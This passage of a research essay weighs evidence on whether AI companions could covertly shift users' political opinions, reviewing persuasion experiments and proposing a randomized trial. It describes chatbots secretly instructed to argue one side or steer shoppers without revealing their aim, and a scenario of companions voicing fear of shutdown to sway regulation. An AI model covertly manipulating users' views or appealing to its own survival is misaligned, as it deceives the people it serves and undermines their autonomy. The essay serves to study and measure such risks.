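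About 23% of participants became sadder about the conversations ending while coming to like the AI less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence. That figure includes participants whose feelings changed only slightly.

These trials test a weaker bond than the one in Barnes's benchmark. Participants spent two or three hours in total with an AI they hadn't chosen, rather than months with a persona made for them. People who seek out a companion may well become more attached.

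People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This points to a difficulty for a political operator, since a companion that spends its time on politics builds less reliance than one that asks about the user's day. However, people found a month of policy debates no less engaging overall than personal conversations, and more helpful. They were being paid and could choose from 25 topics, so this doesn't show that ordinary users would welcome daily political arguments.

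### How easily a bond moves to a new chatbot

People who already have a companion may quickly become attached to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 American users of Replika or Character.AI talked once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Its instructions were little more than to listen, respond and keep its replies short, and it could read the earlier sessions. After each session, participants rated it on the same scales they had used for their own companion.

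In the first week, users' attachment to the new chatbot was 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale than their attachment to their existing companions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think users carried over expectations from their existing companions. The gap widened to 0.8 points in the second week, then narrowed to 0.2 by the fourth, and most other ratings changed in a similar way. But users still rated their own companion about 0.8 points higher on being special and hard to replace.

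Only 84 of the 110 took part in the fourth week. If those who disliked the new chatbot were more likely to leave, the average gap would have narrowed even if nobody had become more attached. But the first week's ratings, collected before anyone had dropped out of the weekly sessions, show that part of a user's attachment to a companion can transfer to a plain chatbot. This helps operators launch new companions, but it also makes it easier for users to replace a companion whose politics annoy them.

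### Whether warmth makes arguments more effective

Someone attached to a companion might believe its arguments more readily, or might agree with it to keep their conversations pleasant. Comparing attached users with unattached ones can't show whether attachment has either effect, because people may become fond of a chatbot after it has persuaded them. The same problem weakens the evidence on trust in content creators. Researchers need to randomly vary the chatbot's warmth and then measure what people believe.

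*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier, and about experts' advice to set aside money for certain risks. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It used the same arguments for everyone, but added greetings, praise and emojis for a random half of participants. For a separately chosen half, it explained the arguments with examples from the person's work, studies or hobbies.

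The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale (interval roughly 1 to 14), and references to the person's background had a similar effect. The assistant with both features, the version most like a companion, was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. With every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

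This is evidence against a large benefit from a friendly manner, but only weak evidence that friendliness does harm. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more, and the effect of warmth was no longer significant after adjustment for the length and readability of the replies. Praise and emojis also do not closely resemble friendship, and participants had no earlier opinion about the flood barrier and nothing to lose by changing their minds.

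Yazan and colleagues also found that people who considered the assistant competent moved further towards its position, while those who felt emotionally comfortable relying on it moved less. The separate effects of these two kinds of trust are hard to estimate, though, because people who rated the assistant highly on one usually rated it highly on the other. Participants also rated their trust after making their decision, so being persuaded may have affected the ratings.

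Research on conspiracy theories gives clearer evidence that facts matter more than friendliness. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, an AI that argued with evidence lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points. An AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning used many more stories and appeals to empathy but lowered belief by only 3.8 points. Telling participants that the conversation was a debate did not noticeably weaken the effect. In the second experiment, a single tailored message, which left no time to build rapport, had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (interval 58% to 101%).

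People who already trusted AI changed their minds more. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2 more points of opinion change. Even participants with fairly low trust moved around 11 points more than a control group, so trust seems to aid persuasion without being necessary for it. However, the study did not assign trust at random. It also measured trust in AI in general, and a companion's user may trust one particular chatbot much more. This kind of trust is also closer to the reputation for accuracy in Barnes's assistant benchmark than to affection.

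Facts may influence political attitudes less than they influence beliefs about conspiracy theories. Some of the null results in *Just the Facts* are also imprecise. For example, the debate comparison could reliably detect a change only if it was more than half the size of the original effect.

Other studies also found that liking and influence don't always go together. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot that shifted the moral judgements of 53 people, who neither liked it more than a control chatbot nor found it more convincing. People liked some of the models tested by Hewitt and colleagues more than others, but weren't noticeably more persuaded by them. The same was true of canvassers who listened well.

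A friendly manner therefore adds little to an argument in a first meeting. A bond that has grown over months could still matter, because it gives people a history of finding the companion right or kind.

### The political conversations in the UK trials

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues may be the best available test of this. About 1,000 people discussed UK policies with an AI that argued for the policies, and rated their support before and after each conversation. The trial also included weekly conversations about moral dilemmas and about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues have not published the policy ratings and are leaving the results on influence to a separate paper.

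The AI's warmth was set at random for each person, so the ratings could show whether warm AIs change opinions more than cold ones. They could also show whether any advantage grows from the first week to the fourth, as it should if attachment makes arguments more effective.

The warm AIs could be less persuasive, because a sycophantic companion may concede as soon as the user objects. In tests before the trials, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than participants experienced.

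Attachment might also affect what people do more than what they think. In the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes changed more in conditions where people said they had learned more (r = 0.85), but signing showed no such pattern (r = −0.16), so something other than information must explain why some conversations produced more signatures. Attachment is one possible explanation, since people often do things for friends without being convinced by an argument. The donation conversations in the UK trials could test this, although giving away part of a £5 bonus is a much smaller commitment than voting.

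### Beliefs about AI itself

Prolonged contact with a warm AI did change people's beliefs about AI consciousness. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AIs are really conscious, have emotions, are aware of their own existence, and feel pain or pleasure when people insult or thank them. Those who had talked to warm AIs scored 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had talked to cold ones. They were also 11 points more likely to say that AIs seem conscious in conversation. Most participants still didn't believe that AIs are conscious.

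In the single-session trial, the difference in belief was 0.9 points and not significant. This suggests that repetition matters, but the timing of the surveys is another possible explanation. The daily users answered straight after their last conversation, whereas the others answered a month after their only one, by which time any effect may have faded. Some of the 4.9-point difference between warm and cold AIs could also come from cold AIs making people more sceptical.

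If the standard deviation of these answers is 25 points, the shift is about 0.2 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of a typical deep canvassing conversation. The warm AI didn't argue that AIs are conscious, but it talked as if it had feelings and experiences every weekday for a month. People may treat such talk as evidence that AIs have feelings, even though it is poor evidence. A companion's warmth gives them no comparable reason to change their minds about a rent cap, so the result doesn't show that a bond with an AI would shift ordinary political views.

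Any conversation with a chatbot might affect people's views on how chatbots should behave, so researchers who study opinions about AI have to allow for this. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group talk to a chatbot too, partly for that reason.

Views about AI can have political consequences. In the most pessimistic scenario in Barnes's 2021 essay, companies facing unwelcome regulation use their companions to influence public opinion about it. Users feel sorry for a companion that seems afraid the new rules will change it or shut it down.

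The UK trials support only part of this scenario. They show that a companion's behaviour can make people somewhat more willing to believe that AIs have feelings, but they don't report whether this changed anyone's opinion of regulation. The belief could also hurt the company. Someone who thinks an AI can suffer may oppose a law that would shut it down, but may equally want one that stops companies from deleting it. Barnes expected technology companies to argue against rights for AIs, since they would not want to grant rights to their own models.

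### Users who campaign to keep a model

Users may fight to keep a companion simply because they don't want to lose it, even if they don't think it is conscious. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some of its users were still campaigning for its return eight months later, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. They took their complaints to a Reddit question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said newer models had become less intelligent. In October, OpenAI was also about to withdraw the earliest version of GPT-4o, which software developers could still use.

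One long-standing campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it after OpenAI stopped. The campaigner did not ask for the training data or the methods. They also praised GPT-4o's grasp of jokes and tone, and considered its understanding of people more valuable than a high test score.

This campaign is evidence that attachment to a model can lead people to act together. It doesn't show how common such attachment is, since a topic can trend on social media without many people behind it. Also, not everyone who wants to keep an old product is attached to it. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition against changes that OpenAI planned for December 2026, mostly gives practical reasons, such as work, education and accessibility.

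GPT-4o's supporters are campaigning against OpenAI, which they accuse of keeping the model locked away. Their attachment to the model evidently didn't make them loyal to the company that made it. A company would have a better chance of using such feelings if a government threatened to take away a popular model, because its users would then want the same thing as the company.

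## How much political persuasion reaches users in ordinary use

In ordinary use, people talk to chatbots about whatever they like, and they rarely choose politics. Even a companion that someone is very attached to can't change their view of a rent cap if rent caps never come up. Almost all the experiments that found large effects avoided this problem by paying people to have a political conversation.

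In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person first receives a message, meaning they come across it and take it in, and then accepts or rejects it. The message's effect on a whole population is the share of people who receive it multiplied by the share of recipients who accept it.

Zaller also argued that the people who are easiest to reach are often the hardest to persuade. Those who follow politics hear more arguments, but they also know more reasons to reject the ones they dislike. An operator would have the same difficulty, because the users with the weakest opinions on rent caps are probably the least likely to bring up the subject.

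### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues (2025) used Zaller's two steps to estimate the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the published version raises the top of the chatbot's range to $75.

For the first step, they bought advertisements. A Meta ad inviting people to talk to a chatbot cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation after adding 5 cents for computing. For the second step, they used the effect from their own survey experiment on immigration, where support for lower university fees was still about 5 percentage points higher after five weeks. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind, each changed mind costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or $74. Offering people $1 to chat lowered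 this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, lowered it to $48.

To calculate what it costs to persuade a voter through advertising, Chen and colleagues had to estimate how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share would remain when the video ran as an ad that YouTube viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which cuts the effect from 5 points to 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand showings, each persuaded voter costs $100.

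With the median answer, the same ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The researchers also didn't discount the chatbot's effect, although people recruited through Prolific were easier to persuade or engage than people who came from Meta. They counted anyone who typed a single message as having had a full conversation, even though 29 of the 102 people in the campaign that paid $1 stopped after one message. On the other hand, newer models have outperformed advertisements in Chen and colleagues' later experiments, which would lower the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter by about a third if that advantage lasts.

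These prices are too uncertain to show which method is cheaper, but $3.63 of the $3.68 spent on each conversation went to finding someone to talk to. A companion's operator already has users, so it would pay only the remaining 5 cents. At that price, the same effect would cost $1 per persuaded person, and money would hardly be an obstacle.

The difficulty of getting people to talk to a chatbot also limits how many a campaign can persuade. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad with the $1 offer, 73 (under 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing this ad to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000, and that a month of YouTube ads reaching 42 million viewers would persuade 21,000. Per million people who see the ad, the chatbot would persuade about 440 and the video about 500, so the rates are similar. The researchers call these people "votes",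 but the experiment measured opinions of a policy. Changing someone's choice between two candidates would probably cost more.

### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

Estimates of how much chatbot use is political range from about 0.5% to 3.9% of conversations, partly because researchers define politics differently. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used two AI models to classify what users wrote in 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, and found that politics came up in 3.9% of them. That figure includes many conversations that most people wouldn't call political, such as asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to a government agency.

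The share was 3.3% on a free service that gave people access to ChatGPT in return for their data, 3.9% on a website for comparing models, and 18.7% among conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. None of these groups is representative of chatbot users. Most political requests were practical, and users expressed opinions in only about a tenth of them.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released on American conversations from April and May 2026. Politics and public records made up about 0.5% of conversations, about the same share as home furnishing, and ranked 66th out of 189 topics. Nearly half of these political and public-records conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20%, or only 0.1 percentage points,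 compared with states that voted later.

Claude's users may be unusual, since they mainly use it for work and school. Only 6% of US adults ever use Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 3% for Character.AI, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Still, political use also appears limited among the general public. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots for information about politics, and 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate.

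An operator promoting a particular policy would get even fewer opportunities than these figures suggest. Someone who has three conversations a day with a chatbot for eight weeks has 168 in all. At 0.5%, fewer than one of them would be about politics, and at 3.9%, six or seven would be. If one political conversation in twenty is about rents, the chance that this person brings up rents during the eight weeks is between about 4% and 28%. The actual share of users who do so would probably be lower, because a few people talk about politics often and most hardly ever do.

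Zu found no substantial increase in political conversations among Americans when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. But those conversations became more opinionated, emotional and ideologically extreme, while conversations in other countries did not. An operator might find users more willing to argue at such a moment, but it would be too late to influence their votes in that election.

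### Eight weeks of covert arguments

The closest test so far of what an operator could achieve is the field experiment that Kalla published in late November 2026. It was long enough for people to get used to a chatbot, and it let them decide what to talk about. Kalla preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the participant's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade.
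- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks with the covert chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of the single overt conversation (0.034 SD against 0.36 SD). On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert chatbot and 21 for the overt conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation.

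Eight weeks of ordinary use don't seem to have made participants in Kalla's experiment much easier to persuade. The 21-point effect is almost the same as the 20 points that Chen and colleagues found for an immigration policy among people talking to their chatbot for the first time. But the policies were different, and no group in Kalla's experiment had the overt conversation without first using the chatbot for eight weeks.

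The covert chatbot's effect was 9% of the overt conversation's. This could be because only 9% of users heard its arguments, which were as persuasive as the overt ones, or because nearly everyone heard them but they were about a tenth as persuasive. If few users heard the arguments, a companion that raised the subject itself could have an effect about ten times as large. If the arguments were weak, raising the subject more often would increase the effect much less.

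Data on ordinary use favor the first explanation, since most people would seldom mention any one policy in eight weeks. But covert arguments are probably weaker too. A chatbot that has to hide its aim can't present dozens of facts for one side without arousing suspicion, and the number of facts it can present seems to be one of AI's main advantages. Some of the covert effect may also have faded, because an argument made in the second week had more than a month to wear off, whereas the overt conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use.

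Chance could also account for part of the covert effect. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would narrow that margin. By this rough calculation, the true covert effect could easily be zero, or it could be around 0.1 SD, which is still less than a third of the effect of the overt conversation.

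An effect of 1 point would be useful to a company with many users. Among a million users who disagree with the company about a policy, it would change 10,000 answers at almost no cost. The figure applies only to users who disagree, because the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. If half of all users already agree with the company, the average shift across all users would be closer to half a point.

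### When people ask a slanted chatbot about politics

Covert influence can have a clear effect when people do talk about politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers created the slant by secretly adding an instruction to every message a participant sent, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" (Petrova, 2025, *Just a few chats with a biased AI*).

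In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Their opinions moved towards the chatbot's slant in five of eight comparisons with the neutral version. In two of the other three, the neutral version also moved people in a liberal direction, which left little room for the liberal version to move them further.

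In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They drafted a budget, discussed the chatbot's feedback with it and then made their final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points (interval 2.4 to 9.0) and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more.

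These results don't contradict Kalla's. Fisher and colleagues required at least three messages about each task, so everyone received the chatbot's slant, and they measured opinions immediately afterwards. Kalla's participants could go eight weeks without mentioning the policy. Fisher's participants also knew little about the subjects in the first task, and 48% asked the chatbot for its opinion in the second.

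Petrova quotes Katharina Reinecke, who co-authored the experiments, wondering what years of use would do if a few minutes have such a strong effect. Kalla's experiment partly answers her question, since eight weeks of use had very little effect when the chatbot didn't bring up politics itself.

Users often fail to notice a slant. In Fisher's experiments, 54% of people with a slanted chatbot recognized that it was biased, even though its instructions were crude. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that only 22% of shoppers reported any bias when a chatbot steered them towards sponsored products, and 15% did when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intentions. An operator could expect most users to miss a careful slant in any single conversation.

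In Fisher's experiments, people who noticed the slant were swayed about as much as those who didn't, though the groups were too small to rule out a difference. But reading about the bias in advance did protect people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. This may be because people who expect bias can argue back from the start, instead of noticing it halfway through, when they may already have changed their minds.

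### AI outreach in the 2026 midterms

A growing number of campaigns used AI to text voters in the 2026 US midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes language models that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. The models record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. The method appealed even to a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI".

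In political texting campaigns that use AI, a person nearly always writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Few voters reply. In Wisconsin, a group working on behalf of a liberal candidate for the state's highest court texted more than 1.1 million people it believed were undecided, and a little over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a 1.7% reply rate for one midterm campaign.

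| Outreach | Audience | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ad offering $1 to chat | 8,253 people | 0.9% sent at least two messages |
| Wisconsin Public Radio, court election | 1.1 million people | about 0.9% replied |
| Tadepalli, one midterm campaign | Voters the campaign targeted | 1.7% replied |
| NPR, clients of the firm Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 0.8% to 1.2% led to a conversation |

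A partner at Vector Political told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, which is much higher than the firm's own totals imply. The gap may exist because campaigns text the same person several times. Most of these figures come from campaigns or companies that sell the service, and both have an interest in making it look successful.

In the campaign Tadepalli cites, 10% to 20% of the people who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, far longer than participants in the survey experiments, but they made up only two or three of every thousand voters the campaign targeted. If 5% of those who replied in Wisconsin changed their minds, the rate Chen and colleagues assumed for their chatbot, the texts won over about 500 people out of 1.1 million. Some of the people who replied may already have been supporters, or may only have wanted the messages to stop.

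Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli similarly points out that people in experiments volunteer their attention and usually treat the AI as a trustworthy source. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, the AI that beat champion debaters always had a paid listener.

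The low response rates support this argument well, as does the record of foreign influence campaigns, which Tadepalli also describes. OpenAI's first report on campaigns that used its models covered five, none of which drew much engagement from real audiences. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli suggests, less convincingly, that people who take part in these experiments must hold their beliefs weakly. Most participants belong to online panels and take surveys on many subjects for money. They may be more open to argument than average, but signing up for a survey is weak evidence that they don't care about immigration.

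Some campaigns are trying other ways to reach voters. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative said that AI agents would telephone voters to persuade them. Other campaigns try to influence the chatbots that voters already use. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic information about him, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). After he published questions and answers about himself on his website, the chatbots began to connect his personal history to his policies. With this approach, a campaign doesn't have to get voters' attention, but it reaches only people who ask about the candidate.

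### Why the election results are weak evidence

Tadepalli also argues that if AI persuasion worked, its effect should have been visible in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. On this argument, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, they lost badly, and the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

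This is weak evidence about AI conversations, because most of that money paid for ordinary advertisements that campaigns had made with AI. A polling error of four points could easily hide the effect of political advertising, which *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts at less than one point. No one knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Polls can also be wrong because they misjudge who will vote, and they would already reflect the new preferences of voters whom an advertisement persuaded early.

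A win is also weak evidence that the texts changed votes. The candidate in Wisconsin won by a wide margin after an AI texted 1.1 million people on her behalf, but so few replied that she would almost certainly have won anyway.

It would also be hard to learn much about a slanted chatbot from election results. Suppose a company had covertly moved the 44% of American adults who ever use ChatGPT by 1 point towards one party. If they vote at the same rate as everyone else, that party's national vote share would rise by about 0.4 points. This could decide a close race, but nobody could detect it in the results. And if no company tried anything like this in 2026, nobody can tell from the results what would have happened if one had.

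### What carries over to companions

Simon and Tadepalli's argument applies less to a companion than to a campaign, because a companion's users already give it their attention. A user who ignores a candidate's texts may still talk to a companion for an hour. But the companion's operator lacks a reason for politics to come up in these conversations.

Talking more often would somewhat raise the chance that a user mentions a given political topic. In the example above, someone who had ten conversations a day instead of three would have a 13% to 66% chance of mentioning rents within eight weeks, if politics made up the same share of their conversations. That share is probably smaller with a companion, since people go to it to talk about their day, their health and their relationships.

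Personal conversations still provide openings for political persuasion. Someone who complains that their landlord has raised the rent hasn't said anything political, and Zu's definition wouldn't count the message. But a companion could easily move from there to rent caps, when the user cares about the subject. Kalla's chatbot waited for the policy to come up, so the experiment doesn't show how well steering the conversation this way would work.

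A companion could also raise the subject without waiting for the user to give it an opening. If a fifth of its users agreed to talk about a policy shortly before a referendum, and the conversation worked as well as the overt one in Kalla's experiment, the average effect on people who disagreed with the operator would be 0.2 × 21, or about 4 points. Waiting eight weeks for openings would produce 1 point. Nobody knows what share of users would agree to talk, but it should be well above the 1% or 2% who answer a stranger's text, because the users are already talking to the companion.

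Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form parasocial relationships with them, though there is little experimental evidence so far that a warm manner helps. Kalla assigned participants a chatbot, so few of them probably had the bond that some users have with a companion they chose.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, and that most people will continue to see little political news. It makes an exception for states that control AI development, which could build their preferred narratives into the technology. A companion whose operator has a political aim is closer to this exception than to a campaign that buys ads, because the operator could slant the answer to any question, even for users with no interest in elections.

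But political messages give some users a reason to leave. A voter in Ohio who receives up to five political texts a day told NPR that they made her "super, super annoyed". Suppose a companion brings up rent caps, and this persuades one user in twenty and drives away one in ten. The company then loses two users for each one it persuades. People who are attached to their companion would probably tolerate more than this voter does, but they might also resent the political talk more, because they came to the companion for something else.

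An operator that raises a subject with everyone also risks exposure. Most people may miss a slant in a single conversation, but if millions of companions began to mention rent caps in the same month, some users would notice the pattern when they talked to each other, and journalists would hear about it. Waiting for users to bring the subject up is much safer, but it had almost no effect in Kalla's experiment.

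## What measurement would settle the question

No study seems to have randomly changed the political lean of a companion that people were already using. Kalla's eight-week field experiment came closest, but it gave people a chatbot they hadn't chosen, covered one policy and never had the chatbot raise the subject. Researchers would have to change only the companion's political lean, leaving people's use of it as it is, to learn whether the experiment's small effect came from weak arguments or from too few chances to make them.

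### Four versions of one companion

Researchers can't assign people a bond with a companion, so they would recruit adults who have used one every week for at least three months. Participants would keep their companion, with its memory and persona unchanged. They would also get a plain assistant, with no persona or memory, for looking things up. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four arms.

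| Arm | The person's own companion | The plain assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Behaves as usual | Behaves as usual |
| Waiting | Argues for one side when the user brings up an issue | Behaves as usual |
| Raising | Argues for one side and also brings up the issues, say once a fortnight | Behaves as usual |
| Assistant | Behaves as usual | Argues for one side and brings up the issues as often as in the raising arm |

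The difference between the waiting and neutral arms measures how far an operator can shift users' views with a political lean they encounter only if they happen to bring up the topic. The difference between the raising and waiting arms measures how much more those views shift when the companion brings it up itself. The assistant arm tests whether it matters that the argument comes from a companion.

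That last comparison has a weakness, because people may ignore the plain assistant. After the final survey, the researchers could therefore pay everyone in the neutral arm to have one ten-minute persuasive conversation, half with their own companion and half with the assistant. Both halves would hear roughly the same amount of argument, so a difference in how far their views shifted would come from the companion itself.

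Unlike Kalla's chatbot, an operator would probably push all users the same way, whatever they already think, so the trial should pick at random which side the companion argues to each person. The trial would also be unlikely to shift public opinion, because the arguments for and against each policy would roughly cancel out across participants.

The versions of the companion should differ only in political lean. If the leaning version were also a little colder, users might turn against its politics for that reason alone. Users reacted badly when Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, and *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) describes a follow-up experiment on whether news of an update that made a companion colder would provoke similar reactions, such as mourning. Raters who don't know which version they are reading should check that all the versions are equally warm.

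The lean should run for at least six months, with surveys after one, three and six months to show whether the effects build up, level off or fade between conversations and get renewed by the next one. The researchers should then switch the lean off and survey users again one month and six months later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect remained a month after one conversation. If much more remains in this study, either repetition has made the change more durable or users are still following sources the companion recommended, such as a podcast.

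### Measuring opinions without giving the study away

As in Kalla and Broockman's canvassing studies, the surveys should ask about many other subjects, so that people don't connect the surveys with the experiment. A separate organization should run them. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends recruiting people from a defined list, such as the electoral roll, to an online survey before the experiment starts. For this trial, the list could be a company's active users. Researchers could also use it to measure how much people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse.

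If the waiting companion has little or no effect, researchers will need chat logs to learn whether users heard its arguments and rejected them or never heard any. Zu's study of chat logs offers a method for classifying the messages. A permissive filter first picks out any message that might be political, and two AI models then label those messages using the same written rules. Zu checked the labels against human judgement before applying the method to the full data. Zu classified only users' messages, but this trial would also have to classify the companion's replies, because a companion can answer a complaint about a landlord with an argument about rent caps.

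The trial should measure behavior as well as attitudes, because the AI conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that led the most people to sign petitions. It should count signatures and donations, collected on a website with no visible link to the app. In the United States, researchers can also use public records to check whether someone voted, but they still need surveys to learn whom that person voted for.

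The issues should range from ones people have argued about for years to ones they have barely heard of. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved opinions of Trump and Harris by a few points at most, but PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that support for a less partisan ballot measure rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics. A trial that tested only rent caps, or only presidential candidates, could easily mislead readers about the other.

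Dropout could seriously bias the result because a political companion will annoy some people into leaving. Suppose 10% of users in the raising arm quit, all of them opponents of the side the companion argues for. If the researchers survey only those who remain, average support will have gone up without anyone changing their mind. They should keep surveying people who have deleted the app and count them in the arm they started in. They should also compare the original opinions of people who stopped answering in each arm. Quitting should be reported as a result too, since an operator would want to know how many users it would lose by having its companion raise politics.

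### How many people it needs

For a comparison of two arms, the number of people required in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², or about 15.7 ÷ d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if there is one. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

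A survey taken before the trial reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in people's final answers comes from differences in what they already thought. If the first survey explains 70% of the variance in the final answers, the researchers need only 30% as many people.

| Effect to detect | No earlier survey | Explains 45% | Explains 70% | Explains 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
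| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 860 | 470 | 300 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 3,450 | 1,880 | 1,190 |
| 0.034 SD (Kalla's covert effect) | 13,580 | 7,470 | 4,070 | 2,580 |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed 45% when they planned their experiment on disclosure. Broockman and colleagues got the 81% by combining many questions about one subject into an index. A single question explained only about 25%, because people answer individual questions somewhat haphazardly. Opinions also drift over six months, so 70% seems a sensible planning figure.

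With 4,070 people per arm, the margin of error would be about 0.024 SD either way, or 0.6 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25. An estimate of zero would then rule out even effects much smaller than a roommate's.

Those are the people who must still be answering surveys at the end. Broockman and colleagues found that about 75% of people who had completed one online survey answered the next. In the companionship trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% finished, but it lasted only four weeks. At 75%, each arm would have to start with about 5,430 people and the whole trial with 21,700. At $5 per person per survey, six surveys would cost up to about $650,000, which is a lot but not unreasonable. Recruitment is the bigger obstacle. If one adult in twenty uses a chatbot for company, the researchers would have to screen more than 400,000 people to find enough participants.

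Researchers also can't tell who in the waiting arm would have used the companion, so people who never use it dilute the measured effect. Canvassing experiments have the same problem. In an example from Broockman and colleagues, canvassers reach only 20% of the voters they try to visit. A 5-point effect on those voters averages out to 1 point across the whole group, and detecting it takes about 80,000 survey responses, compared with 3,200 if canvassers reached everyone. The usual remedy is to give the control group a placebo visit, as in the Working America studies, and compare only the people who opened the door.

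A companion trial's logs show who brought up an issue in each arm, so the users who did so in the neutral arm can serve as a placebo group with almost no extra work. Suppose 10% of users in each arm mention rents, and the companion's political lean shifts their views by 0.34 SD and nobody else's. The effect across the whole arm is then 0.034 SD, which takes 4,070 people per arm to detect. Comparing only those who mentioned rents takes about 41 people per arm, which would require 410 users in each arm.

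This shortcut works only for the first issue a user brings up. Until then, the two companions have behaved identically, so the people who mention rents in one arm should resemble those who mention them in the other. After one argument, some users may avoid politics and others may seek it out. The shortcut also doesn't work for the raising arm, where the companion decides when the subject comes up.

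*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month experiment, shows how difficult these numbers are for a small team. The experiment would recruit 600 to 900 people. A third would use an AI freely, a third would use one instructed to present several perspectives, and the rest would get no AI from the researchers. The researchers would survey everyone at the start, after three months and after six. To protect privacy, they would record the topics of conversations but not the text.

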